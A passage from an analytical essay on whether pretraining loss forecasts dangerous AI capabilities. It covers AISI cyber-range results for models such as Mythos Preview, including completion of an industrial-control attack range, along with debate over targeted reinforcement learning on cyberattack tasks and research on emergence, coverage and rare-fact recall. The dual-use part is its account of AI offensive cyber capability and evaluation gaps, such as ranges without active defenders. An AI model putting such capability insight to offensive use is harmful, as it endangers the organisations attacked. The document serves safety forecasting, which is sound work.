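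A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control industrial equipment. It could test knowledge of rare facts, since far less public text covers industrial systems than office networks. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computing sections, so its failure revealed little about its industrial knowledge. AISI reports that the newer checkpoint was the first model to complete the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It therefore either knew any specialised facts the range requires or could work them out.

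AISI has also found that a model's scores on narrow cyber tasks can slightly overstate how well it carries out long attacks. It tested an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody can download, that did about as well as Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks. On the long ranges, the model did only as well as Opus 4.5, which is about three months older than Opus 4.6. This is only a hint that linking steps takes something beyond the individual skills, because the result covers one model and the gap is small.

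*AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, describes an open set of cyber ranges with separate tasks for breaking into websites and moving through internal networks. It concludes that leading models already complete a "non-trivial fraction" of both.

AISI's ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and don't penalize the model for setting off alarms. A real attacker might need to know how a particular company's monitoring works. That could be a truly rare fact, and these ranges don't test whether a model knows it.

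### Cyber skill and general capability

If dangerous cyber skill depends on general skill, a model that is unusually good at cyber tasks should also be unusually good in general. Epoch AI's indices allow a rough check. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. It accounts for each benchmark's difficulty, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. For a June 2026 review, Epoch AI adapted the method to about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits.

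Mythos Preview reached its score on the cyber index about 7 months before the trend since early 2025 would have, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

In May 2026, *How good is Mythos?* estimated a smaller lead. It pooled the cyber results then available and put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead, or 2.6 months at the optimistic end. GPT-5.5 came out slightly further ahead. Most of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Epoch AI could include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview's lead was largest. The essay was published too early to include them and relied heavily on CyberGym, an older benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym is essentially saturated, meaning that the best models are so close to the highest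 achievable score that it can no longer separate them.

Some early comparisons also used a weaker version of Mythos Preview than Anthropic's partners received. Epoch AI's figure is therefore the better estimate for building exploits, but the model may not have been 7 months ahead at every kind of cyber work.

The general index has no official score for Mythos Preview. *How good is Mythos?* estimates a score of about 160.4 using public benchmark results and Epoch AI's own code, or 161.5 with a different choice of coding benchmarks. The trend was 159.6 on 9 April, according to Epoch AI, so the model was one to two months ahead. Claude Fable 5, a related Anthropic model released in June, has an official score of 162.5 against a trend of 162.0, a lead of about two weeks.

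Mythos Preview therefore seems to have been further ahead at building exploits than it was in general. GPT-5.5 shows a similar pattern. The standard version was 3 months ahead of the trend on the cyber index but about a month behind on the general index, where it scored 158.7 when the trend was at 160.1. The uncertainty ranges for Mythos Preview overlap, so its true gap could be small.

Such a gap wouldn't necessarily mean that cyber skill is separate from general skill, because the general index also includes subjects, such as mathematics, that matter less to an attacker. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have long scored higher on software engineering than their general scores would predict. Cyber skill may follow coding more closely than it follows the overall average. But *How good is Mythos?* puts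 Mythos Preview only about three months ahead on SWE-bench Pro, the coding benchmark where its result was strongest and most credible, so coding may explain only part of a seven-month lead.

Anthropic's own version of the general index, by contrast, shows Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of trend. On that measure the general jump is about as large as the cyber jump, so there is no extra cyber gain to explain. However, Anthropic's trend covers only its own models, while Epoch AI's cyber trend covers every developer's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos #3*, finds Anthropic's result unsurprising because Mythos Preview is larger than its predecessors and should gain from its size as well as from general progress over time.

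### How fast cyber and software skills have grown

Another way to look for a shared cause is to compare rates of progress. AISI estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cyber tasks was 16 minutes.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend predicted. For general software tasks, AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Over a year, the time horizon grows about 5.9-fold with a doubling time of 4.7 months and about 7.2-fold with one of 4.2 months.

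These similar rates are weak evidence that general skill is driving both, because developers could have been improving two separate skills at about the same pace. The similarity is also recent. In November 2025, AISI's estimate for cyber tasks was 8 months, nearly twice the estimate it made three months later.

The measurements have limits of their own:

- Only six of the cyber tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so its true time horizon is beyond what these tasks can measure.
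- AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.
- Each model could use only 2.5 million tokens per task, a fortieth of the maximum on the ranges. AISI chose the limit to keep results comparable over time, and it understates what the models can do.

The 4.7-month estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of the earlier models is left out, so it doesn't depend on a single result. But nobody knows yet whether the two newest models reflect a faster trend or a one-off jump.

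### Where Mythos Preview's skill came from

In its April announcement, Anthropic attributes the model's cyber skill to general gains in coding and reasoning, as Carlini and colleagues did. *Claude Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's page about the programme, adds that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find and fix that software's weaknesses.

Carlini and colleagues said only that they had not explicitly trained for these abilities. A news summary, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, overstated this, saying that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. The original statement could still be true if the training included some security exercises among a much larger number of coding tasks.

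Beren Millidge, who works on post-training, proposed a different explanation soon after the April announcement. He suspects that Mythos Preview was the first model whose developers seriously used reinforcement learning on cyberattack and defence tasks. He calls this highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

Part of his case is that such training would be easy to set up. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the result, and checking whether an attack succeeded is much easier than carrying one out. Anthropic already had the software for training models on coding tasks, and it had been building cyber tests for its safety evaluations.

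Millidge also points out that Mythos Preview improved enormously on cyber tasks, a good deal on software engineering and less on most other things. He expects a larger pretrained model to bring broad, modest gains, so he takes a sharp gain in one area as a sign of targeted training. Epoch AI's later results fit his explanation, since they show a bigger lead in exploits than in general capability.

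But a modest general improvement could also produce a sharp gain in exploits, because building an exploit, like completing the 32-step range, takes several successes in a row. Opus 4.6 scored 155.0 on the general index, so the estimates for Mythos Preview imply a rise of about 5 to 7 points. The frontier normally takes four to six months to gain that much. The rise coincided with a tenfold increase on ExploitGym, and nobody has shown that it was too small to be the cause.

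The two explanations overlap. Millidge thinks the model's existing coding skill was a necessary starting point, because reinforcement learning can only build on attempts that sometimes succeed. Rare facts are not the main obstacle in either explanation.

Anthropic's and Millidge's views differ on how much warning a forecaster would get. If Anthropic is right, tests of general coding and reasoning should have given advance warning of cyber skill, and average loss would have helped to the extent that the improvement came from pretraining. If Millidge is right, a developer can raise cyber skill sharply without changing the pretraining loss. The newer checkpoint's better results on AISI's ranges make that possibility hard to dismiss. However, AISI doesn't identify what changed between the two versions, and with only ten attempts each, the increase from three completions to six could be chance.

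Anthropic could settle most of the question with a controlled experiment. It would give two copies of one pretrained model the same post-training, except that one copy would get no tasks that involved finding or exploiting weaknesses. If the copy trained without those tasks still did nearly as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitGym and the ranges, general improvement would be the main cause of the jump. If it did little better than Opus 4.6, Millidge would be right about the cause. A simpler step would be to let an outside auditor inspect the list of training tasks, which would show whether Anthropic used targeted training but not how much it contributed.

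Outsiders can test Millidge's explanation against a prediction he made. He expects that similar reinforcement learning could bring existing open models to about Mythos Preview's level of cyber skill, and that this will probably happen within a year, by about April 2027. The result would support his explanation over Anthropic's only if the open model caught up on cyber tasks while staying well behind Mythos Preview at ordinary coding. A model that caught up on both would fit Anthropic's explanation just as well.

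## How far average loss tracks general skill

Average loss tracks general skill only if two conditions hold. First, models with similar losses at the end of pretraining must have similar skills. Second, the gains from later training stages, including any targeted cyber training that Mythos Preview received, must be small or predictable from the loss.

### Models with equal loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) directly tested how loss relates to skill in pretrained models in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained three models from scratch, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They trained the two smaller models on 3 trillion tokens and the largest on 2.5 trillion. About every 43 billion tokens, they saved a checkpoint and recorded its loss and its scores on 12 tests, six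 in English and six in Chinese. The tests covered factual questions, common sense, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exams and mathematical word problems.

For each test, Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, and the points for all three models fell on the same curve. A small model trained on more text scored about the same as a large model trained on less when their losses were equal. The team then trained 28 more models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens of text, and these largely followed the same curves. Most of the points they took from published graphs of Meta's LLaMA models did too. The exception was the largest LLaMA model, which early in its training scored lower than smaller ones at the same loss.

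The rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996 for TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and −0.804 for MMLU, a large set of exam questions in subjects from history to law. These correlations are weak evidence on their own, because anything that improves steadily during training will correlate with falling loss. Models of different sizes also got nearly the same score when they had the same loss, which is better evidence that loss tracks general skill.

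Scores on TriviaQA, a closed-book test of facts, followed loss as closely as scores on any other test. In these models, lower loss meant both more knowledge and better reasoning, so loss alone couldn't distinguish gains in reasoning from gains in knowledge. Quiz questions are also mostly about fairly well-known facts, and scores on rare facts may relate to loss differently.

### Thresholds

Scores on eight of the tests improved smoothly from the start. On MMLU, on its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and on English and Chinese versions of a set of mathematical word problems named GSM8K, every model stayed at chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. On MMLU, which has four options per question, that meant about 25% correct. Below a loss of 2.2, scores rose as the loss fell. Du and colleagues describe such an ability with a simple formula:

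$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss, $\eta$ is the threshold, and $f$ is a function that rises as the loss falls.

Suppose a forecaster has four models with losses of 2.6, 2.5, 2.4 and 2.3, and all of them score 25% on MMLU. The forecaster may correctly predict that the next model will have a loss of 2.1. But the four scores fit any threshold below 2.3 equally well, and they don't show how steeply scores will rise once loss falls below it. Loss predicts scores very well once the whole curve is known, but someone forecasting a new dangerous ability has usually seen only the flat part.

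If all hard tasks had the same loss threshold, a forecaster could find it with harmless tests. Du and colleagues were surprised that their four tests agreed so closely, but these were two kinds of test, each in two languages. The researchers suspect that the tests had a threshold at all because the questions were difficult. Harder tasks may have lower thresholds, and the value of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

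Some researchers argue that sudden jumps of this kind come from all-or-nothing marking, which gives a model no credit for getting closer to the right answer. Du and colleagues checked this on MMLU and C-Eval with two measures that give partial credit: the probability the model gave to the correct option, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. By both measures, the models did no better than guessing until their loss reached the threshold. The Brier score did improve before then, but it got no better than 0.75, the score for giving each of four options a probability of 25%.

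Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) survey this dispute in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and conclude that graded measures smooth out some jumps but not all. In one kind that remains, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one much better at the task than the other. A forecaster who knew the typical threshold could then still be wrong about a particular model.

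A single task can also depend on several abilities that appear at different times. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained a small model on number sequences that broke off and later resumed after a label. The model learned to continue a resumed sequence well before it learned to use the label to identify which sequence was resuming. The researchers found a similar gap in checkpoints of OLMo, an open language model. On a translation task, OLMo learned to continue an answer before it learned to begin one. A model would fail a task that needs both abilities until it learned the later one, however good it was at the other.

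### What the model has read

All the models that Du and colleagues trained read the same mixture of text. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, studied what happens when the text changes. Using more than 6,000 checkpoints, they compared models that differed in training text, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), architecture, size, the length of text a model can take in at once, and the settings of the training algorithm. For each checkpoint, they measured the loss on broad text and the loss on the correct answers to test questions. One formula described the relation well:

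$$L_{\text{test}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{test}}$$

$E_{\text{text}}$ and $E_{\text{test}}$ are the lowest losses that any model trained on that text could reach, and the researchers fitted $K$ and $\kappa$ to the data. Changing the model size, text length or training settings did not shift the curve. Changing the tokenizer or architecture usually shifted it only a little, but changing the training text shifted it a lot.

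The table compares six of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and trained on about 8 billion tokens. Llama is a transformer, the standard design for language models, and Mamba is a very different design. FineWeb-Edu contains educational web pages, C4 contains a broader range of web pages, and the Pile is a mixture of many kinds of text, used here without its copyrighted parts. The loss on broad text is an average over five collections, including these three. Lower numbers are better.

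| Training text | Model | Loss on broad text | Loss on test answers | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 | 4.46 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 | 4.51 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |

The Llama models trained on FineWeb-Edu and C4 had the same average loss on broad text, 3.58, but the FineWeb-Edu model did much better on the tests. The Llama model trained on the Pile had the lowest loss of the three but did far worse on the tests than the FineWeb-Edu model, so choosing the model with the lowest average loss would not have selected the one that did best on the tests.

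Most of the difference between the FineWeb-Edu and C4 models comes from MMLU, which makes sense because exam questions resemble educational pages. The C4 model was slightly better on two tests of everyday common sense. The MMLU figures are also rather unstable. A slightly smaller Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.52 on MMLU answers, compared with 2.24 for the larger model. This was still well below the 5.56 of its C4 counterpart.

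These were small models, and frontier developers may use more similar mixtures of text. Still, average loss is a risky way to compare models from two developers, or two generations of models from a developer that has changed its training text. Filtering out hazardous documents also changes the text, so a forecaster could not assume that loss and skill were still related in the same way afterwards.

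In the same experiments, the formula worked even on a hard science test where the Mamba model never beat chance. This suggests that the loss on correct answers can show progress before a model reaches the threshold where its score starts to rise. It can't show when the model will reach that threshold, though, because the wrong options may also be getting more probable.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) state this as a rule in *Small-Scale Experiments*. Loss fully captures capability as long as the training data stay the same, but the relationship no longer holds when the data change. They checked the rule on two versions of the transformer and found that scores on several easy tests had the same relationship to loss in both.

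They also found that loss itself is harder to forecast from small models than people commonly think. They trained models of 4 million to 34 million parameters and used them to predict the loss of larger ones. They found no usable trend when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, and needed 256 for an accurate one. Predictions far beyond the measured sizes were still unreliable, because separate samples of training runs gave very different estimates of the lowest loss a model could reach.

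### Single tests and averages of many

Even when models train on the same text, loss predicts scores on some tests much better than on others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined results that Samir Gadre and colleagues published for 46 tests. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores got worse, rose and fell, varied too much to show a clear pattern, showed no trend, or jumped suddenly.

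The text used to measure loss mattered too. When the researchers measured loss on web pages, models trained on the RedPajama collection seemed to improve sooner on CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, than models trained on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed, even though the models and their test scores were the same.

Experimental details can also change the result. Two research projects shared 10 tests, and the trends had different shapes on three of them. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell as loss changed in the first project, which offered fewer answer choices, but improved smoothly in the second.

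The 39% figure may understate how well loss tracks skill. One reading test showed no trend in the second project because the models there covered too narrow a range of losses, but it did show a trend across the wider range in the first. Some other flat results could come from models that had not reached a threshold, as happened with the smaller models Du and colleagues trained. Lourie, Hu and Cho say their conclusion applies to current practice and that better methods might overcome the problem.

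According to Du and colleagues, Gadre and colleagues had more success with averages, and could describe the relation between loss and the average error rate across many tests with a simple power law. This is consistent with irregular results on separate tests, because the irregularities partly cancel out in an average. General skill is much closer to an average over tests than to any one of them. Average loss could therefore track general skill well and still predict one dangerous ability poorly, because that ability is a single task with its own irregularities.

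### Why a lower loss can hide weak spots

Developers rarely release a model straight from pretraining, so a forecaster also needs to know whether a lower loss leads to a better model after post-training. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains why it may not. The argument starts from Best-of-N, a procedure in which a model writes $N$ answers to a problem and a checker picks the best one. Earlier studies had found that a model's Best-of-N results are a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning.

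For an answer $y$ to a problem $x$, let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the answer's probability in the training data and $\hat\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the model gives it. If the first is 50 times the second, the model needs roughly 50 times as many attempts to produce that answer as someone drawing answers from the data would. The coverage profile is the share of answers, drawn from the data, for which this ratio is at least $N$:

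$$\text{Cov}_N = P\!\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

A high value is bad, despite the name, because it means a large share of answers is too unlikely for the model to find reliably in $N$ attempts.

The average loss on whole answers is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio, plus a constant that depends only on the data. The coverage profile measures how often that logarithm reaches $\log N$. A few very large ratios may barely affect the mean, but each one belongs to an answer that the model will probably never produce.

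A model with lower average loss can still be much worse at some problems. For example, two models might face a set of problems for which the answers in the training data are always correct. Model A makes every correct answer about 2.7 times less likely than it is in the data, which adds 1 nat of loss per answer. Model B matches the data perfectly on 90% of problems, but makes the correct answer about 3,000 times less likely on the other 10%, which adds 8 nats for each of those. Model B's average extra loss is lower, at 0.8 nats against 1. But with 100 attempts per problem, model A solves practically all of them, while model B has only about a 3% chance of solving each problem in its weak tenth. Reinforcement learning on those problems would have very few correct answers to reinforce.

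Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on a small reasoning task, finding paths through networks. Average loss kept falling during training, but coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage also predicted success better than average loss did when the model had many attempts. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest average loss would have meant missing better ones.

Long answers make the average even less informative. Chen and colleagues prove that

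$$\text{Cov}_N \le \frac{D}{\ln N - 1}$$

where $D$ is the mean shortfall over a whole answer, in nats, and $N$ is larger than $e$. A low enough loss does guarantee good coverage. But $D$ adds up over all the tokens in an answer. A tiny shortfall of 0.01 nat per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. With 100 attempts, the formula then only guarantees that the model misses no more than 277% of answers, which is no guarantee at all.

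Real coverage is often much better than this. In the path-finding task, $D$ grew in proportion to the length of the answer, while coverage stayed about the same. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which heavily penalises a model for every training example to which it assigns almost no probability. A model that does this for many examples therefore cannot fit the data best. As a result, pretraining tends to improve coverage even when the average loss doesn't show it.

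Their argument is like the dilution problem, but for skills. A large weakness confined to a few kinds of problem hardly changes the average, and a dangerous task could be one of those few. But the theory assumes that the training data contain reasonably many successful answers to the task, which may not be true of a rare hazard. Nobody can calculate the coverage profile exactly for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true probabilities. Chen and colleagues also say that the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed are unknown.

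### What reinforcement learning adds

Researchers can approximate coverage by letting a model try each problem many times and counting how many it solves at least once. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used this measure on mathematics problems and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from various points in pretraining. Checkpoints that solved more problems within a fixed number of attempts before reinforcement learning generally also did so afterward. This fits Millidge's point that reinforcement learning can only build on attempts that sometimes succeed.

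The mathematical training left scores on six general, non-mathematical benchmarks essentially unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example solutions, lowered those scores by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. If frontier models behave the same way, reinforcement learning on one kind of task would raise skill at that task without raising general skill much. Millidge suspects this pattern in Mythos Preview, though frontier developers train on a far wider range of tasks.

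The pretrained model also seems to determine which problems post-training will fix. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) reports that separate reinforcement learning runs improve many of the same problems if they start from the same model, and that these problems are specific to that model. This supports Rathi and Radford's view that pretraining supplies the capabilities and post-training makes them usable. But it doesn't show that a single number such as average loss can be used to identify a model's capabilities. The paper's best predictions came from testing existing checkpoints.

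Stronger evidence that average loss tracks general skill comes from chess. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models that learned from records of human games, then from examples of reasoning about moves, and finally through reinforcement learning with answers a computer could check. Pretraining loss predicted how often a model succeeded on its first attempt after all three stages. Models pretrained on more data gained more from the same additional reinforcement learning. Results were similar for a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

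These results are compatible with Chen and colleagues' findings. The chess models all learned the same game from the same kind of data and were scored on their first attempt, whereas Chen and colleagues found that coverage predicted success better than average loss mainly when models had many attempts. Even in chess, forecasting success required knowing the amount of reinforcement learning as well as the loss. The best way to divide a training budget also shifted towards reinforcement learning as the budget grew. If frontier developers divide their budgets this way, pretraining loss will explain less and less of the difference between their models.

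*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) shows theoretically how much a simplified model can improve after pretraining. The model learns from a mixture of answers with and without written-out reasoning. When reasoned answers make up less than a third of the data, the model has difficulty learning the task during pretraining, but a few rounds of reinforcement learning can bring it to perfect accuracy. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the share of reasoned answers.

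A made-up case shows why so few rounds are enough. Suppose that reasoned answers are always right, quick guesses are right half the time, and the model at first writes out its reasoning in 1% of its attempts. In each round, the model trains only on its own correct answers, which include all the reasoned answers but only half the guesses, so the odds of a reasoned answer double. The odds start at 1 to 99, so after seven rounds the model reasons in more than half of its attempts. The pretraining loss would be a poor guide to this change, because reasoned answers were only 1% of what the model first produced.

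Scores from an intermediate stage can mislead a forecaster as well. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) compared models' scores after supervised fine-tuning with their scores after later reinforcement learning. More passes over the same example solutions during fine-tuning could significantly raise a model's first score but lower its final one. Adding examples improved both scores for a model from the French company Mistral, but for models in Alibaba's Qwen3 family it substantially improved the first score and left the final one unchanged.

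### More attempts and better tools

A developer or user can also improve results without changing the model's weights at all. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, and someone can recognise a correct solution, the chance of at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a task in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a more than 99% chance in 500. Its pretraining loss is the same however many attempts it gets. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller.

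The gain also depends on how easily someone can check an attempt. Checks are quick in a cyberattack, which is probably one reason larger token budgets helped so much on AISI's ranges. In a biology laboratory, a check may take days of work and use up materials. A model with a given loss could therefore be much more dangerous in computer security than in biology.

Better tools can have a similar effect, as they did for one model on ExploitBench. Forecasters who rely on loss have to assume a particular set of tools and budget, and attackers may later have better tools or a larger budget.

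Testing the premise directly on a frontier model released in 2026 would require the model's loss on a text sample also used for other models, along with its scores before and after post-training. Anyone can make these measurements for an open-weight model if the developer also releases the version from before post-training. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish them. The scores from before post-training would be especially useful for Mythos Preview, because they would show how much of its skill at building exploits it already had when pretraining ended.

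## How models learn rare facts and join them

Du and colleagues found that quiz scores closely track average loss, but this relationship may not extend to rare facts, which a model sees only a handful of times in training. The counterargument holds only if models either learn such facts anyway or use them well when someone supplies them. A difficult task may also require a model to join facts from several documents.

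### How often a fact has to appear

In an early study, *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took thousands of quiz questions and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The method is crude, since in a check of 300 documents counted this way, only a third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

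The number of relevant documents still predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when 10 documents were relevant and more than 55% when 10,000 were. People who could see the source text did best on the questions about rare facts, so those questions were not harder in themselves. The researchers also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had many relevant documents in the first run, which suggests that the model could recall those facts because it had trained on the documents.

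On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. If that trend continued, matching human accuracy would require an unrealistically large model. The paper estimates a quadrillion parameters in its introduction and more than a quintillion in its detailed analysis.

Giving the models the right paragraph from Wikipedia raised their accuracy dramatically, especially on rare facts. Giving them three paragraphs picked by an ordinary search program also helped. These results support the idea that someone can give a model the facts it lacks. But the questions made it obvious what to look for, and Wikipedia had the answers. Someone with a failed experiment may not know what to look for and may have no source that contains the answer.

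Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured recall in newer models. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated service checked whether the references existed. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1 for accuracy and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this formula:

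$$\text{score} = \sigma(1.48\log_{10} P + 0.46\log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The coefficients make sense if $P$ is the number of parameters in billions. $S$ is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which stands in for how much of the model's training text covers it. The function $\sigma$ keeps the score between 0 and 1.

About 1.2 million scholarly works cover climate change, and 32 cover preventing school dropout in rural areas. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts scores of 0.58 on climate change and 0.15 on rural dropout. For one with 405 billion parameters, it predicts 0.81 and 0.35. The larger model's predicted scores are higher on both subjects, but its score on rural dropout is still lower than the smaller model's score on climate change.

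In this formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as having about 1,600 times as many works on the topic. New papers on a subject mostly add new facts, so a topic with 1,600 times as many papers does not repeat each fact 1,600 times as often. The formula therefore doesn't show that repetition has little effect.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model with a known size (1.6 trillion parameters), scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on rural dropout, although their rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are long extrapolations, and both are much lower than the estimate from BLOOM.

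Size and topic together explain 60% of the variation in scores. Models of the same size but with different training had scores up to 0.23 apart, so a forecaster can't infer a model's knowledge from its size alone. The study is correlational and covers only one kind of fact. One of its authors co-founded the checking service, but the other four compared the service's verdicts with human ratings and found no case where it had accepted a fabricated reference.

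The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which larger models do better on average but still fail on uncommon knowledge.

### Thresholds for single facts

Smith and colleagues' smooth curve is an average over many facts, and recall of any one fact may change abruptly. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, tested this by inventing biographies and mixing them with educational web pages. They controlled the share of biographies in the training text and could count exactly how many facts each model had memorised.

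A model with 410 million parameters memorised almost none of the facts in a set of biographies when the biographies made up 30% or less of its training text. When they made up 40%, it recalled about 80% of the facts. Below this threshold, more training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a smaller model still recalled almost none of the facts after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

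Gu and colleagues explain this as competition for limited space. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever lowers the total loss most. A fact that rarely comes up saves little loss, so a small model gains more by using the same space for common patterns in web text. As models grow, the remaining gains on web text shrink, and at some size the fact becomes worth storing. If loss on web text falls with model size $M$ as a power law with exponent $\alpha$, the lowest frequency at which a model learns a fact is

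$$f_{\text{threshold}} \propto \frac{1}{M^{\alpha+1}}$$

They predicted an exponent of 1.28 from their loss measurements and measured 1.15 on the biographies. With the measured value, a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer. Three families of open models followed a similar pattern on questions about real people and places, with Wikipedia page views used as a proxy for frequency.

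As with the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, small models could all score close to zero on a rare subject, so their scores would not help predict that a large model will do well. The improvement would also barely change average loss, because the subject makes up so little of the data.

Models can learn some reasoning tasks suddenly, as they do some facts. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump when they mixed in examples of calculating the slope between two points. The task is very simple, but a model with too few examples failed to learn it, just as it failed to learn the biographies.

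### Facts that a model has stored but cannot recall

A model can answer a question wrongly even if it has learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original passage up to the answer and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they removed the passage and asked about the fact in four ways, with two wordings in each direction. They counted a model as knowing a fact only if it usually answered all four correctly.

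GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning, and 11% or 12% with it.

The gap between storing a fact and recalling it was widest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had stored, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones directly but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning before answering raised the figure for rare facts by about 20 percentage points.

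That is weaker support than it seems for the premise that rare facts don't hold models back, because developers are likely to include Wikipedia, even its obscure pages, in their training data and to give it priority. A detail from one old conference paper has no such advantage. The storage test also gives the model about a hundred words of context, which someone asking for help usually wouldn't have.

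The results also make it harder to separate factual knowledge from general skill. More inference compute made models better at retrieving what they had already stored, so a model can become more knowledgeable in practice without any change in its weights or pretraining loss. The effect could be large in tasks that need several facts. If a task requires five rare facts and a model recalls each one independently, raising the chance of recalling each fact from 63% to 83% raises the chance of recalling all five from about 10% to about 40%.

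### Knowledge favours parameters and code favours data

If facts take up space in a model, making the model larger should improve its knowledge more than its other skills. Roberts and colleagues tested this by studying how best to use a fixed amount of training compute.

Training a model takes roughly $6pt$ arithmetic operations, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $t$ is the number of training tokens. With a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, a developer could train a model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million parameters on 5 billion. Developers usually choose the size that gives the lowest average loss. Roberts and colleagues asked whether the same size is best for each skill.

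They used nine compute budgets, from $6 \times 10^{18}$ to $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, and models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on 19 datasets, nine for closed-book knowledge questions and ten for code. Some of the datasets were different parts of the same benchmark. For each dataset, they measured the loss on the correct answers. They formed their hypotheses on nine of the datasets and checked them on the other ten.

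The best model for every knowledge dataset was larger and trained on less text than the model with the lowest average loss, while the best model for every code dataset was smaller and trained on more text. The comparison uses a formula Meta had published for the model size with the lowest average loss, so any error in that formula also affects these results. One code benchmark gave such an extreme result at small budgets that the researchers left it out of their averages.

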